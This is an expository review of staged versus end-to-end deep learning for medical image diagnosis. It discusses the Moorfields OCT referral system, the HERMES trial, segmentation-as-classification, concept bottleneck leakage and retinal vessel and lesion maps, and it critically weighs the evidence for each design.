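A first stage can pass on a map of the image instead of a hard gate's yes-or-no decision. The map is made by segmentation, which gives every point in the image a label, such as "retina" or "fluid". A second stage can then work from the map instead of the original image. Every patient reaches the second stage, but any mistake in the map carries over, and the second stage cannot use anything the map leaves out.

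### From scan to map to referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* describes the best-known system of this kind, which De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) built at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system takes a three-dimensional OCT scan of the macula, the central part of the retina, and recommends one of four actions. It recommends urgent referral for abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina, which can destroy sight quickly, and semi-urgent referral mainly for swelling. It recommends routine referral for other macular disease and only observation for eyes with none of these conditions.

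The first stage labels every point of the scan with one of 15 classes. Some are normal anatomy, some are signs of disease such as fluid inside the retina, and three are faults in the scan, such as a gap left by a blink. To train this stage, ophthalmologists labelled 877 scans by hand, marking only about 3 of the 128 slices in each. This took as much work as marking 21 scans completely, but let the team include many more patients.

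The second stage learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, each with a known diagnosis and referral decision. The team ran these scans through the first stage and trained the second on the resulting maps. It therefore learned from the same kind of imperfect map it would receive in use. Koh and colleagues' knee study lacked this advantage because its two halves were trained separately. Besides the four referral options, the second stage gives a probability for each of ten diagnoses.

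Parts of many scans are ambiguous, and even specialists would label them differently. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of each network, with different random starting values and the training data in a different order. Each segmentation network $s_i$ draws its own map of the scan $x$, and each classifier $c_j$ processes all five maps. The probability of referral option $r$ is the average of the 25 results:

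$$P(r\mid x)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}c_j\big(s_i(x)\big)_r$$

A single map gives each point one label, so it doesn't show any doubt about that label. The five maps together pass this doubt on to the next stage. If three of them show fluid and two don't, both readings count towards the referral.

The team tested the system on 997 patients and used the patients' full later records to establish the right decision for each. The system was wrong for 55 of them, or 5.5%. Of eight eye specialists and optometrists who worked from the scan alone, the best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse. When they also had a retinal photograph and clinical notes, five of the eight performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation for a patient who needed urgent referral. The researchers had left out unreadable scans, including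 three from the test set, and conditions with fewer than ten cases.

### The same error rate without the map

De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single-stage version. It used almost the same network as the second stage, with a small layer added to take the raw scan. It learned from the same 14,884 scans and referral decisions. Five copies of this network, averaged together, also had an error rate of 5.5%.

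On this scanner and with this much data, producing a tissue map before diagnosing neither raised nor lowered accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues take this result as support for the two-stage design, because the map has other advantages. That seems fair, but the result also weakens one of their arguments. They write that single-stage networks typically need millions of labelled scans, yet their own single-stage network matched the two-stage system with fewer than 15,000.

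The comparison has several limitations. With 997 patients, the paper's statistical test could detect a difference from 5.5% only if the other rate was below 3.9% or above 7.3%. The single-stage network used settings chosen for the second stage of the other system, so it might have improved with its own tuning. It also averaged 5 results, while the other system averaged 25. Even with equal totals, the two designs may have failed on different patients.

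The classifier in this system receives only the map, so the map determines the diagnosis, which is not true of the lesion maps in HierarchiRetina. A Moorfields doctor can therefore see the basis for the referral by looking at the map. In one difficult case, an 84-year-old man had an advanced loss of retinal tissue that called for routine referral, but the system wrongly recommended urgent referral. Its map showed material under the retina that suggested earlier abnormal vessels, which gave a doctor a specific finding to check.

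### Moving to another scanner

The strongest argument for the map concerns new equipment. All the training scans came from a Topcon machine. Scans from a Heidelberg Spectralis have higher contrast and show the tissue beneath the retina more clearly. When the team ran these scans through the unchanged system, the segmentation networks labelled some of that tissue as extra layers of retina, and nearly half of the referral decisions were wrong.

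The team then hand-labelled parts of 152 Heidelberg scans, 527 slices in all, and retrained the segmentation stage but not the classifier. They also tried this on a smaller scale for a third machine, a Zeiss Cirrus.

| Scanner | Scans used to train segmentation | Wrong referral decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 877 Topcon | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| Heidelberg, before retraining | 877 Topcon | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
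| Heidelberg, after retraining | 877 Topcon and 152 Heidelberg | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |
| Zeiss, before retraining | 877 Topcon | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| Zeiss, after retraining | the earlier scans and 6 Zeiss | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |

The improvement on the Heidelberg machine is far too large to be chance, although with four errors in 116 patients, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The Zeiss result is weaker because the improvement was only four fewer errors.

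For the repair, De Fauw and colleagues added 152 Heidelberg scans and redesigned the segmentation network so that scans from each machine first pass through a short separate branch, then through shared layers. They kept the 877 Topcon scans in the training set and used another 112 Heidelberg scans to choose settings. The extra data was still modest compared with the 14,884 scans with referral decisions, which they did not have to collect again.

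The experiment lacks the same test on the single-stage network. De Fauw and colleagues trained and tested that network only on Topcon scans, and neither their methods nor their supplement reports how it did on scans from the Heidelberg machine, with or without retraining. They showed that a team can adapt the two-stage system by replacing one part, but not that the single-stage system would have been harder to adapt. Someone could have retrained the single-stage network on the same 152 scans, labelled with referral decisions instead of drawings. If those labels had been enough, this might even have taken less work, because nobody would have had to draw on 527 slices.

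The maps were still useful as a warning, because the five segmentation networks drew strongly different ones for the unfamiliar scans. After retraining, the networks agreed on most structures. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that software could use such disagreement for automatic quality control, though they did not test this. Disagreement among five single-stage networks could also reveal a problem, but it would not show where in the scan the problem was, as the maps do.

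### What the map leaves out

If two scans produce the same map, the classifier must give them the same diagnosis, even if the scans differ in a way that matters. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not work directly for diseases whose signs are missing from the map, which allows one label per point. They mention inflammation, which varies by degree, and the nerve fibre layer, which may matter in glaucoma and dementia. They propose a richer map, with several labels per point or extra channels for continuous measurements.

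A richer map would need more annotation, and someone would still have to decide in advance what to include. A single-stage network can use signs that nobody thought to label. This helps when the signs are real, but the network may also learn harmful shortcuts. Training the map and the diagnosis together is a possible compromise. Experts in the Moorfields study improved when they had the photograph and notes as well as the scan, with the largest gains on several routine conditions. Neither system received this extra information.

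### The Moorfields system in optometry practices

DeepMind presented the 2018 results as research that still had to be turned into a product and go through clinical trials and regulatory approval. It expected the technology to transfer to other scanners fairly easily. According to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Breakthrough in AI technology to improve care for patients*, the hospital could use an approved product free for five years. The hospital's *DeepMind Updates* later announced that Google Health had taken over DeepMind's agreements.

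Progress from there was slow. Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who helped lead the work, told AOP (2019), the British optometrists' association, that the team had built a "concept car" and now had to turn it into a vehicle for everyone. In Eye on Optics' *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, he explained that experimental code has to be rewritten, with every line reliable and documented, before it can become a medical device. He added that distributing and supporting software is hard for a hospital whose main work is caring for patients.

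The HERMES trial tested the system outside the hospital, on patients recruited from British optometry practices between 2021 and 2023. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. The trial's longer report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), explains that the system supported scanners from two manufacturers, and that 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format. Poor scan quality was not the main reason, because the trial accepted only people with good scans. A team can retrain the segmentation stage for a new scanner, but this helps little if the software cannot open that scanner's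 files.

Among the 204 people it could process, the system correctly identified 163 of the 169 who needed a referral (96% sensitivity) and 7 of the 35 who did not (20% specificity), so it would have sent 28 people to hospital unnecessarily. For urgent referrals, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 90%. The system assigned the wrong urgency to 14.8% of the necessary referrals, compared with 2.8% for human assessors, who had the patient's history and preferences as well as the scan.

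The low specificity seems to come from the referral rule more than from misread scans. In a post hoc analysis, Sharma and colleagues compared the system's recommendations with its preset rules instead of clinicians' decisions. By that standard, every referral it recommended was correct. The 2018 rules reserve observation for eyes with none of the listed diseases, so an eye with mild disease gets at least a routine referral. A clinician might leave such a patient with the optometrist. Misreading also had some effect on performance, since the system detected only 68.1% of the diagnoses in the clinicians' reference standard and only 82.6% under its own rules.

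HERMES did not include a single-stage system for comparison, so its results don't favour either design. They do show that a 5.5% error rate among hospital patients did little to predict how the system would perform elsewhere. In the trial's main comparison, which used no AI, hospital clinicians who reviewed the optometrists' scans remotely made 1 unnecessary urgent referral out of 27, compared with 24 out of 38 under the usual arrangement.

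Keane has since worked on AI that could reduce both undertreatment and overtreatment of wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal vessels leak. The Ophthalmologist's *Optimizing nAMD Treatment with AI* (2026) reports that the study included both Topcon and Heidelberg scanners. Testing on two makes from the start avoids being surprised later by differences between scanners, as happened in 2018.

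### Turning a mask into a yes or no

A fixed rule can sometimes replace the second learned network. In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to mark the diseased area of an image and then used such a rule to get the diagnosis. A pixel counts as diseased if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.5, and the image counts as positive if it has more than 100 such pixels. The rule suits diseases that occupy a definite place in the image, but not tasks such as estimating age from a bone X-ray, where there is no particular area to mark.

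The argument for this approach starts from the fact that most of a "diseased" image is healthy. Let $X_k$ be the value of pixel $k$, let $S_k$ be 1 if that pixel is diseased, and let $y$ be 1 if any pixel in the image is. Under some simplifying assumptions,

$$P(X_k\mid y=1)=\lambda\,P(X_k\mid S_k=1)+(1-\lambda)\,P(X_k\mid S_k=0),\qquad \lambda=\frac{P(S_k=1)}{P(y=1)}$$

If the diseased area fills 0.6% of a positive image, $\lambda$ averages 0.006, and a typical pixel from a positive image looks almost like one from a negative image. Labels on individual pixels remove this dilution. Hooper and colleagues use the equation to prove that diseased and healthy pixels differ more than pixels from positive and negative images do. The proof covers one pixel at a time, while a real classifier uses the whole image. The proof therefore explains why segmentation might help but doesn't guarantee that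 it will.

The table shows how much segmentation raised the average AUC on three tasks, as a percentage of the AUC from ordinary classification.

| Task | Images | Gain with 10% of training data | Gain with all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung on chest X-rays | 19,237 | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| Melanoma on skin photographs | 2,750 | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Neck fractures on CT scans | 2,018 | 2.8% | 6.1% |

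Segmentation did better in all six comparisons. On the first two tasks, the gain shrank as the training data grew. This fits the Moorfields result, where a single-stage network trained on nearly 15,000 labelled scans gained nothing from a map. But for neck fractures, the gain grew with more data. The theory doesn't explain this, though it does predict the largest benefit there because the targets were the smallest.

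The approach also reduced reliance on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so most X-rays of a collapsed lung also show a tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and so tend to miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Hooper and colleagues tested both designs on patients with a collapsed lung but no tube and on patients with a tube but no collapsed lung. The classifier's AUC was 0.58, barely better than chance, and the segmentation model's was 0.84. The drawn masks mark only the collapsed area, so a network that marked the tube would have done badly in training.

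Masks also let the researchers check whether a correct answer was based on the right part of the image. The segmentation model detected 74% of neck fractures, but only 55% when a detection also had to be in the right place. For about a quarter of the fractures it seemed to find, then, the model had marked the wrong place. For collapsed lungs, the same check lowered the detection rate only from 87% to 85%. Researchers can't run this check on an ordinary classifier because it gives no reliable location.

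### Is it the map or the extra labels?

One objection is that the comparison is unequal, because a mask marks which pixels are diseased, while an image label indicates only that some of them are. Segmentation may have performed better mainly because of this extra training information, rather than because the design was staged.

Hooper and colleagues examined this with artificial images made of 16 coloured squares. Networks had to tell whether any square was navy blue. One network learned from a single label per image, another from 16 labelled pixels, one in each square, and a third from all 12,544 pixels. The network with every pixel labelled needed the fewest images to learn the task, and the one with 16 labelled pixels came second. The number of labels therefore explains part of the advantage. But even 16 labels show where the blue square is, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the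 effect of the design from that of the extra information.

A third kind of model in the medical experiments provides better evidence. It learned from both masks and image labels, but gave the diagnosis through a separate output instead of deriving it from the mask. It did worse than the mask rule on all three tasks, both with 10% of the data and with all of it. It had the same masks to learn from, so extra labels alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers tried only one type of network for this model and several for the others, which may have held it back somewhat. Network size does not seem to explain the gains over ordinary classification, because a larger classifier still did worse than a smaller segmentation model on chest X-rays and skin photographs.

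The medical experiments matched the number of images, not the hours of work, so they don't directly show a developer how best to spend an annotator's time. Some of the chest X-ray results help a little. With 198 masks, segmentation reached an AUC of 0.86. A classifier reached 0.74 with 198 image labels and 0.90 with 3,978. Segmentation also reached 0.90 when 3,780 image labels were added to the 198 masks and used to correct masks that the network had drawn itself. With masks for all 3,978 images, it reached 0.96. So a few hundred masks helped a lot when labels were scarce, but thousands of image labels, which can often be taken from existing records, did as well as the combination of masks and labels. Existing tools can also reduce the work. For the neck fractures, a ready-made network outlined the vertebrae, and the researchers only had to select the broken ones.

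### Macular scans with and without segmentation

In *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning*, Kaothanthong, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues (2023) examined whether segmentation improves the diagnosis of macular disease, a question raised by the Moorfields comparison. They sorted 14,327 OCT images from a Bangkok hospital into seven classes, one of them normal. They gave the same type of classifier either cleaned-up images, maps drawn by a neural network called RelayNet, or images divided by graph-cut, a method that finds edges where the brightness changes and needs no training.

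| Input to the classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up image | 62.55% | 95.16% | 93.14% | 0.97 |
| RelayNet map | 72.90% | 96.20% | 93.92% | 0.97 |
| Graph-cut image | 71.36% | 96.42% | 94.80% | 0.97 |

Accuracy is high throughout because, for any one disease, most images belong to the other six classes. Sensitivity rose by about 10 percentage points with either method. The equal AUCs suggest that all three versions ranked the images about equally well, so part of the gap in sensitivity may come from different classification thresholds. However, specificity also rose by about a point, and a change of threshold alone would not raise both.

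The objection about extra labels doesn't apply to the graph-cut method, which uses none. If its gain is real, simplifying the image was enough to help. Kaothanthong and colleagues suggest that graph-cut makes the boundaries clearer while keeping the texture of each layer, whereas RelayNet replaces each layer with a flat colour.

The evidence is not strong. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.059 for the difference in accuracy between graph-cut and the cleaned-up images, but the main text gives 0.049, which is on the other side of the usual 0.05 cutoff. All the images came from one make of scanner, and the study had no outside test set. Each eye had six scans, and the researchers gave all six the same disease label, although some had probably missed the diseased area. This may have lowered the sensitivity of all three versions, perhaps by different amounts.

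### Separate lesion detectors

A system can also look for each type of lesion separately and combine the results. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist at the University of Iowa, is a prominent advocate of this design. The slides for his talk *The Bidirectional Relationship between AI and Neuroscience* describe detectors for microaneurysms, exudates and bleeds, modelled on how a clinician's brain processes an image. He says such detectors are robust to racial bias and to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that make a network give the wrong answer. He also says that they can be explained and that developers can test each one by itself.

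A system that finds lesions before diagnosing is plausibly more robust than a single-stage network. To turn a healthy result into a diseased one, an altered image would have to make the detector respond to something like a lesion, while a single-stage network might respond to a faint pattern anywhere. A detector that concentrates on the lesion should also depend less on the colour of the retina's background, which varies between ethnic groups. But if the detector is itself a learned network, an attacker can target it. A detector trained mostly on one group's photographs may also miss lesions that stand out less against another group's retinas.

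Abràmoff has a direct commercial interest in the answer. He discloses that he is a founder, investor, director and consultant of Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, and that he holds patents. His slides cite sources for the claims but contain no test data. IDx-DR passed a preregistered clinical trial before US regulators authorized it, but a trial of one system cannot show that its design is better than another.

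Research from outside the company partly supports Abràmoff's claims. Hooper and colleagues' chest-tube experiment shows that a network trained to mark the disease itself can depend much less on a shortcut. But the Moorfields system also identified tissue changes before making a diagnosis, and an ordinary change of scanner made nearly half of its decisions wrong. Neither experiment tested lesion detectors for diabetic retinopathy, used deliberate attacks or compared ethnic groups. A direct test of his claims would train both designs on the same photographs, make the same small changes to the test images, and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each ethnic group.

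## Training one network from image to diagnosis

A lesion detector of the kind Abràmoff recommends learns from lesions that people have marked, and its training doesn't depend on whether the final diagnosis is right. A single-stage network learns from the diagnosis itself, and training adjusts every layer in response to each diagnostic error.

### One objective for every layer

Training a network means measuring its error on an example and then changing its internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that the early layers have weights $\theta$ and turn an image into features $z$, and that the later layers $f$ turn those features into a diagnosis. If $L$ is the error in the diagnosis, the chain rule of calculus shows how to adjust the early layers:

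$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

The middle factor is how strongly the diagnosis depends on each feature, so the early layers change most where a change would affect the diagnosis. Training a separate segmentation stage involves no such factor. The simplest form of that training counts every mislabelled pixel equally, although missing a tiny microaneurysm can change a grade and misplacing the edge of a large vessel usually can't.

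A hard gate's yes-or-no output stays the same when its weights change slightly, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient used to train those weights on the final diagnosis is also zero. Developers who want to train a gate this way need it to pass on a probability instead.

*Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares separately trained stages with a single end-to-end network. Separate stages may be trained for incompatible goals, and their errors accumulate. But in an end-to-end network, developers can't measure how well each part works or process the intermediate features. Training can also be slower, because an error signal from the final answer is noisier and less informative than one from each step.

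### What an intermediate output can lose

The theoretical argument for a single network is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. In words, processing an image cannot add information about the patient's diagnosis. Let $Y$ be the diagnosis, $X$ the image and $Z$ an intermediate output calculated from the image alone. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It splits into two parts:

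$$I(Y;X)=I(Y;Z)+I(Y;X\mid Z)$$

The last term is the information about the diagnosis that remains in the image but is missing from $Z$. It cannot be negative, so

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;X)$$

The two sides are equal only if $Z$ keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the diagnosis. The same inequality applies to the layers of a single-stage network, which also discard most of the image. But training on the diagnosis influences what these layers discard, whereas the designer of a pipeline fixes the interface in advance.

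The inequality limits the best possible system, which would use the exact relationship between images and diagnoses. A real network has to learn that relationship from a limited number of patients, so it makes extra errors. A fixed interface can raise the lowest achievable error and still reduce the total error if it makes the task much easier to learn. The first stage can also learn from other data, such as hand-drawn maps of different patients. The inequality concerns only the information in one image, so it doesn't account for what a network learns from such maps.

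Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case. An image has $d$ numbers, a linear formula with some noise turns them into $k$ findings, and another turns the findings into the diagnosis. They compared two separately trained halves with one direct model. For large training sets, the ratio of the extra errors is at most

$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is the variance of the noise in the findings divided by the variance of the noise in the diagnosis. With 10 findings, 1,000 input numbers and findings a tenth as noisy as the diagnosis, the staged model has at most 10% of the direct model's extra error. If the findings are ten times as noisy as the diagnosis, the limit is 91%, which guarantees almost no benefit. The calculation assumes that the findings contain everything relevant to the diagnosis, so it leaves out the main cost of a fixed interface.

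In the knee X-ray experiment, a model that learned the findings first needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end network trained on all of it. Radiologists grade arthritis from the same findings that make up the model's middle layer, which probably explains why predicting them first lost so little accuracy. On the bird photographs, the end-to-end network and the jointly trained bottleneck did better than the other two designs at every size of training set.

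### Gulshan's network and the heart-tracing challenge

In the years after 2016, single networks seemed to work better than multi-stage systems. Gulshan and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on about 128,000 retinal photographs. Earlier programs had relied on hand-designed features, and the new results suggested that a network could find better ones by itself.

However, a staged system also improved greatly in the same period. According to *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging*, an older system from Abràmoff's group detected referable retinopathy with 96.8% sensitivity but only 59.4% specificity. When the group adopted deep networks, specificity rose to 87% with no loss of sensitivity. The newer system still detected lesions first and based its diagnosis on them. Much of the progress may therefore have come from learned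 features, which both designs can use.

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2020 has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Teams had to identify 27 heart conditions from 12-lead electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The organizers used 66,361 recordings, including 10,000 from an undisclosed source that they used only for testing, and weighted each mistake by the harm it could do. Hong and colleagues analysed the methods of the 41 teams in the final ranking and found that all of the top ten had trained end to end.

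The top ten teams all used end-to-end models, but so did 33 of the 41 teams overall. If the design made no difference, a top ten consisting only of end-to-end teams would still occur about 8% of the time. Hong and colleagues write that the end-to-end models performed "considerably better", but their test of the scores gave a p-value of 0.139, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The ranking also can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the type of model. Only eight teams were not end-to-end, and seven teams used hand-designed features with no deep network, so it seems that at most one team built a staged system from deep networks. The challenge therefore compared deep learning with older methods and provided almost no evidence about how to arrange deep networks. Skill is another confounder, because each team chose its own method and the stronger teams may have preferred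 the newer one. All ten top teams first applied standard signal processing such as filtering or resampling, so even the winning networks didn't start from raw recordings. Hong and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the task.

### Pretrained networks and the need for labels

Critics often object that single-stage training needs too many labelled images. Developers have turned to foundation models, which learn general visual features from large collections of unlabelled images before being adapted to a diagnosis. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies in pathology, radiology and ophthalmology, describes this adaptation as needing little additional labelling.

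Recent experiments suggest that pretraining reduces the number of labelled scans needed, though by different amounts across tasks and datasets. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (2025) measured how much blood the heart's chambers pump out with each beat. With half of the labelled scans, the pretrained model was at least as accurate as a standard network trained on all of them without pretraining. On two of the datasets, a fifth of the labels was enough. For chest CT, *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) reports that its model, trained on a tenth of the labels for one task, beat every rival trained on the full set. On a lung cancer task, it significantly outperformed one rival when both were trained on 40% of the labels. The rivals were also pretrained foundation models, so these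 results are better evidence of which pretraining works best than of how much pretraining reduces the need for labels.

Pretraining seems to help less with segmentation maps than with diagnoses. In *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026), the advantage over training from scratch on classification tasks was about the same with half the labels as with a quarter, roughly 35% in relative terms. Losing labels hurt segmentation more, and its Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted area and the correct one, fell from 68.3% to 61.5%. If this pattern is general, pretraining weakens one argument for staged systems, because drawn maps would remain the more demanding labels to collect.

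All of these are developers' tests of their own models, and the reduction in labels depends on the images. *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning* (2025) found that a prostate MRI model needed far fewer labels than training from scratch when the mix of good and poor scans was the same in training and testing. When the mix differed, performance changed significantly. A clinic whose images are poorer than those from the hospital that supplied the training data may therefore not get the reported reduction.

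### Shortcuts, and whether cropping removes them

Training on the diagnosis alone encourages shortcuts, because it rewards any feature that predicts the label. For example, Hooper and colleagues' classifier for collapsed lungs relied on chest tubes.

One proposed remedy is to crop the image to the organ, or segment it first, so that the network never receives the misleading part. Whether this works depends on where the shortcut is. Cropping an X-ray to the lungs would remove a hospital's label in the corner of the film, but not the chest tube beside the collapsed lung. Nor would cropping an image remove differences between cameras, which affect the colour and sharpness of the whole picture. Staging did not prevent this in the fundus cascade, where one classifier had learned to recognize the camera. Segmentation did help with the chest tubes, but Hooper and colleagues' masks marked the disease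 itself, which is harder than outlining an organ.

Koh and colleagues tested whether named findings also help. They cut birds of 200 species out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images, so the background no longer indicated the species. A perfect crop of the bird would have kept the networks from using the background as a shortcut, but they received the whole picture.

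| Design | Error on ordinary photographs | Error with shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Findings and species trained jointly | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Findings first, then species | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Halves trained apart | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The named findings helped because many species share a feature such as a black wing, so training showed the network that feature against several backgrounds. The protection was only partial, as the bottleneck networks still made about twice as many errors as on ordinary photographs, both on the species and on the findings. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of findings to help. In medicine, if doctors record a finding mostly at one hospital, a network could use the same shortcut to predict that finding as it would to predict the diagnosis.

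### Correcting a finding by hand

A concept bottleneck lets a person change a finding and get a new diagnosis. If the network has predicted findings $\hat c=g(x)$, a radiologist who disagrees about finding $j$ can replace $\hat c_j$ with the right value $c_j$, and the second half of the network, $f$, recalculates the diagnosis. An ordinary end-to-end network does not allow this. Koh and colleagues tried to estimate the ten knee findings from the inner layers of such a network, but the typical error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottlenecks, and changing an estimate would not have changed the diagnosis.

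They simulated the corrections by substituting radiologists' recorded values, in a fixed order chosen on separate data. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error in arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. That improvement is larger than any difference between the designs before correction. The simulation assumes that the corrections are right.

The training method affected how well corrections worked. Training the two halves separately gave slightly worse diagnoses without corrections but the best diagnoses when all ten findings were corrected, because the second half had learned from correct findings. In joint training, the effect of corrections depended heavily on the weight $\lambda$ given to the findings. With $\lambda=0.01$ instead of 1, replacing the predicted findings with the true ones made the knee diagnoses slightly worse.

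Another of their comparisons bears on whether staged systems do well because of their design or their extra labels. They trained a network to predict the findings alongside the diagnosis, without using one to derive the other. On the birds it had the lowest error, 16.2%. On the knees its error was 0.425, about two-thirds of the way from the plain end-to-end network's error to that of the best bottlenecks. The extra labels alone may therefore account for most of the bottleneck's advantage there. With masks, Hooper and colleagues found instead that deriving the diagnosis from the map worked better than predicting it as a separate output.

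### Leakage: hidden information in the findings

The odd result with $\lambda=0.01$ suggests that the predicted findings no longer represented the findings they were named after. Suppose a network gives one knee a 91% probability of a bone spur and another 94%. A radiologist would take both to mean "spur", but the network can learn to use the small difference to encode how severe the arthritis is. Researchers call it leakage when a predicted finding carries information about the diagnosis that the real finding does not.

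*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates two forms. In task leakage, the predicted finding $\hat C_i$ tells more about the diagnosis than the true finding $C_i$ does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

In inter-concept leakage, a predicted finding carries extra information about the other findings. Neither form of leakage breaks the data processing inequality, because the network calculates $\hat C_i$ from the whole image, and $\hat C_i$ can therefore contain any information in the image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about a finding, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Leakage can arise because the usual training encourages sufficiency by rewarding accurate findings, but does not penalize extra information.

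Leakage makes the list of findings a poor explanation and makes corrections less reliable. When a radiologist replaces a probability with the right answer, she also removes the hidden information that the second half of the network depends on. The diagnosis can then get worse even though every finding is correct, as happened with the knees.

Leakage can occur even when the predicted findings are accurate, so it needs a separate test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the findings by how closely they relate to the diagnosis. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the least related findings and another on the network's predictions of them. If the second classifier diagnoses better, the predictions must contain information beyond the findings themselves. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage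 in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate this extra information directly, but they validated their measure mainly on artificial data, and its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

The most obvious remedy, passing on only "yes" or "no" for each finding, removes the extra information carried in the decimals but doesn't prevent all leakage. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage persists with yes-or-no findings, and that networks still separate classes whose findings are indistinguishable. A network can use some of the many combinations in a long list of findings to encode extra information. They instead choose the findings most relevant to each diagnosis, arrange them in a hierarchy, and allow different diagnoses only when the findings differ. They report much less leakage with this method.

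Training the two halves separately is a simpler protection, because the second half learns only from true findings and never learns to use a hidden signal. On the bird data, this lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points compared with joint training. Part of that gap arises because the second half receives imperfect findings only once the system is in use, so removing leakage alone probably lowers accuracy by less.

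Some leakage is useful if the list of findings is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that confining a network to the named findings can greatly reduce its accuracy. PARAGraph's whole-image branch addresses the same problem by adding a visible second route to the diagnosis. That seems better than a hidden route for a doctor checking a result, because the system at least doesn't present its findings as the full reason.

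### A vessel map trained with and without the diagnosis

A picture used as an intermediate output can lose its meaning in the same way. Yang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *VesselMetaKAN*, built a retinopathy grader whose first stage outlines the retina's blood vessels. They trained that stage on three public collections with hand-drawn vessels and the second on other photographs, which had grades but no drawings. The second stage receives the photograph itself and multiplies its features by a factor that is larger near vessels:

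$$F'=F\,\big(1+\gamma\,(0.3+0.7\,P_v)\big)$$

Here $F$ is a feature at a point in the photograph, $P_v$ is the first stage's probability that the point is on a vessel, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. The map therefore directs the grader towards the vessels without hiding the rest of the eye.

Yang and colleagues then tried training both stages together, by adding half the error in the vessel map to the error in the grade. The Dice score of the vessel map fell by about 3 points, from the 83.7% that the separately trained stage had reached, and grading accuracy fell by 0.4%. They explain that training on the grade had pushed the map towards whatever separates the grades and away from the true course of the vessels.

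The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because 0.4% of the 733 validation photographs is about three eyes, and accuracy varied by as much between repeated runs of the separately trained system. Yang and colleagues report no confidence interval and only one weighting of the two errors. A different weighting might have preserved the map, as a larger $\lambda$ did for the knee findings. The experiment supports their decision to keep the stages separate in this system, but it does not show that joint training is generally worse.

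It is also unclear how much the vessel map helps. In its best run, the full system was 75.4% accurate, compared with 69.3% for an ordinary network, but its AUC was lower (0.810 against 0.867). The full system also had a new type of output layer and a training method meant to help it adapt to varied images. Yang and colleagues tested each of these alone, and both did worse than the ordinary network. They never tested the map alone, so the results don't show which combination produced the gain in accuracy.

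On a French collection that neither system was trained on, the full system was 68.1% accurate and the ordinary network was 62.4% accurate. Both scores were about 7 points lower than on the original photographs. If locating the vessels first had removed shortcuts specific to those photographs, the full system's accuracy should have dropped less than the ordinary network's.

### Lesion maps without lesion labels

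Quellec, Al Hajj and colleagues (2020), in *ExplAIn*, took a different approach to the map. Their network has to base its retinopathy grade on a map of lesions, but it learns the map from grades alone, with no drawings. It assigns every pixel to the background or to one of five unnamed lesion types. For each type, it keeps only the highest probability found anywhere in the photograph. The probability of a grade $n$ or worse is then

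$$p_n=\sigma\Big(\sum_{m=2}^{6}w_{m,n}^2\,\max_{\text{pixels}}P_m+b_n\Big)$$

where $P_m$ is the map for type $m$, $b_n$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The squared weights are never negative, so each lesion can only add to the evidence for disease. Anyone can look up the pixel that contributed most and how much it contributed.

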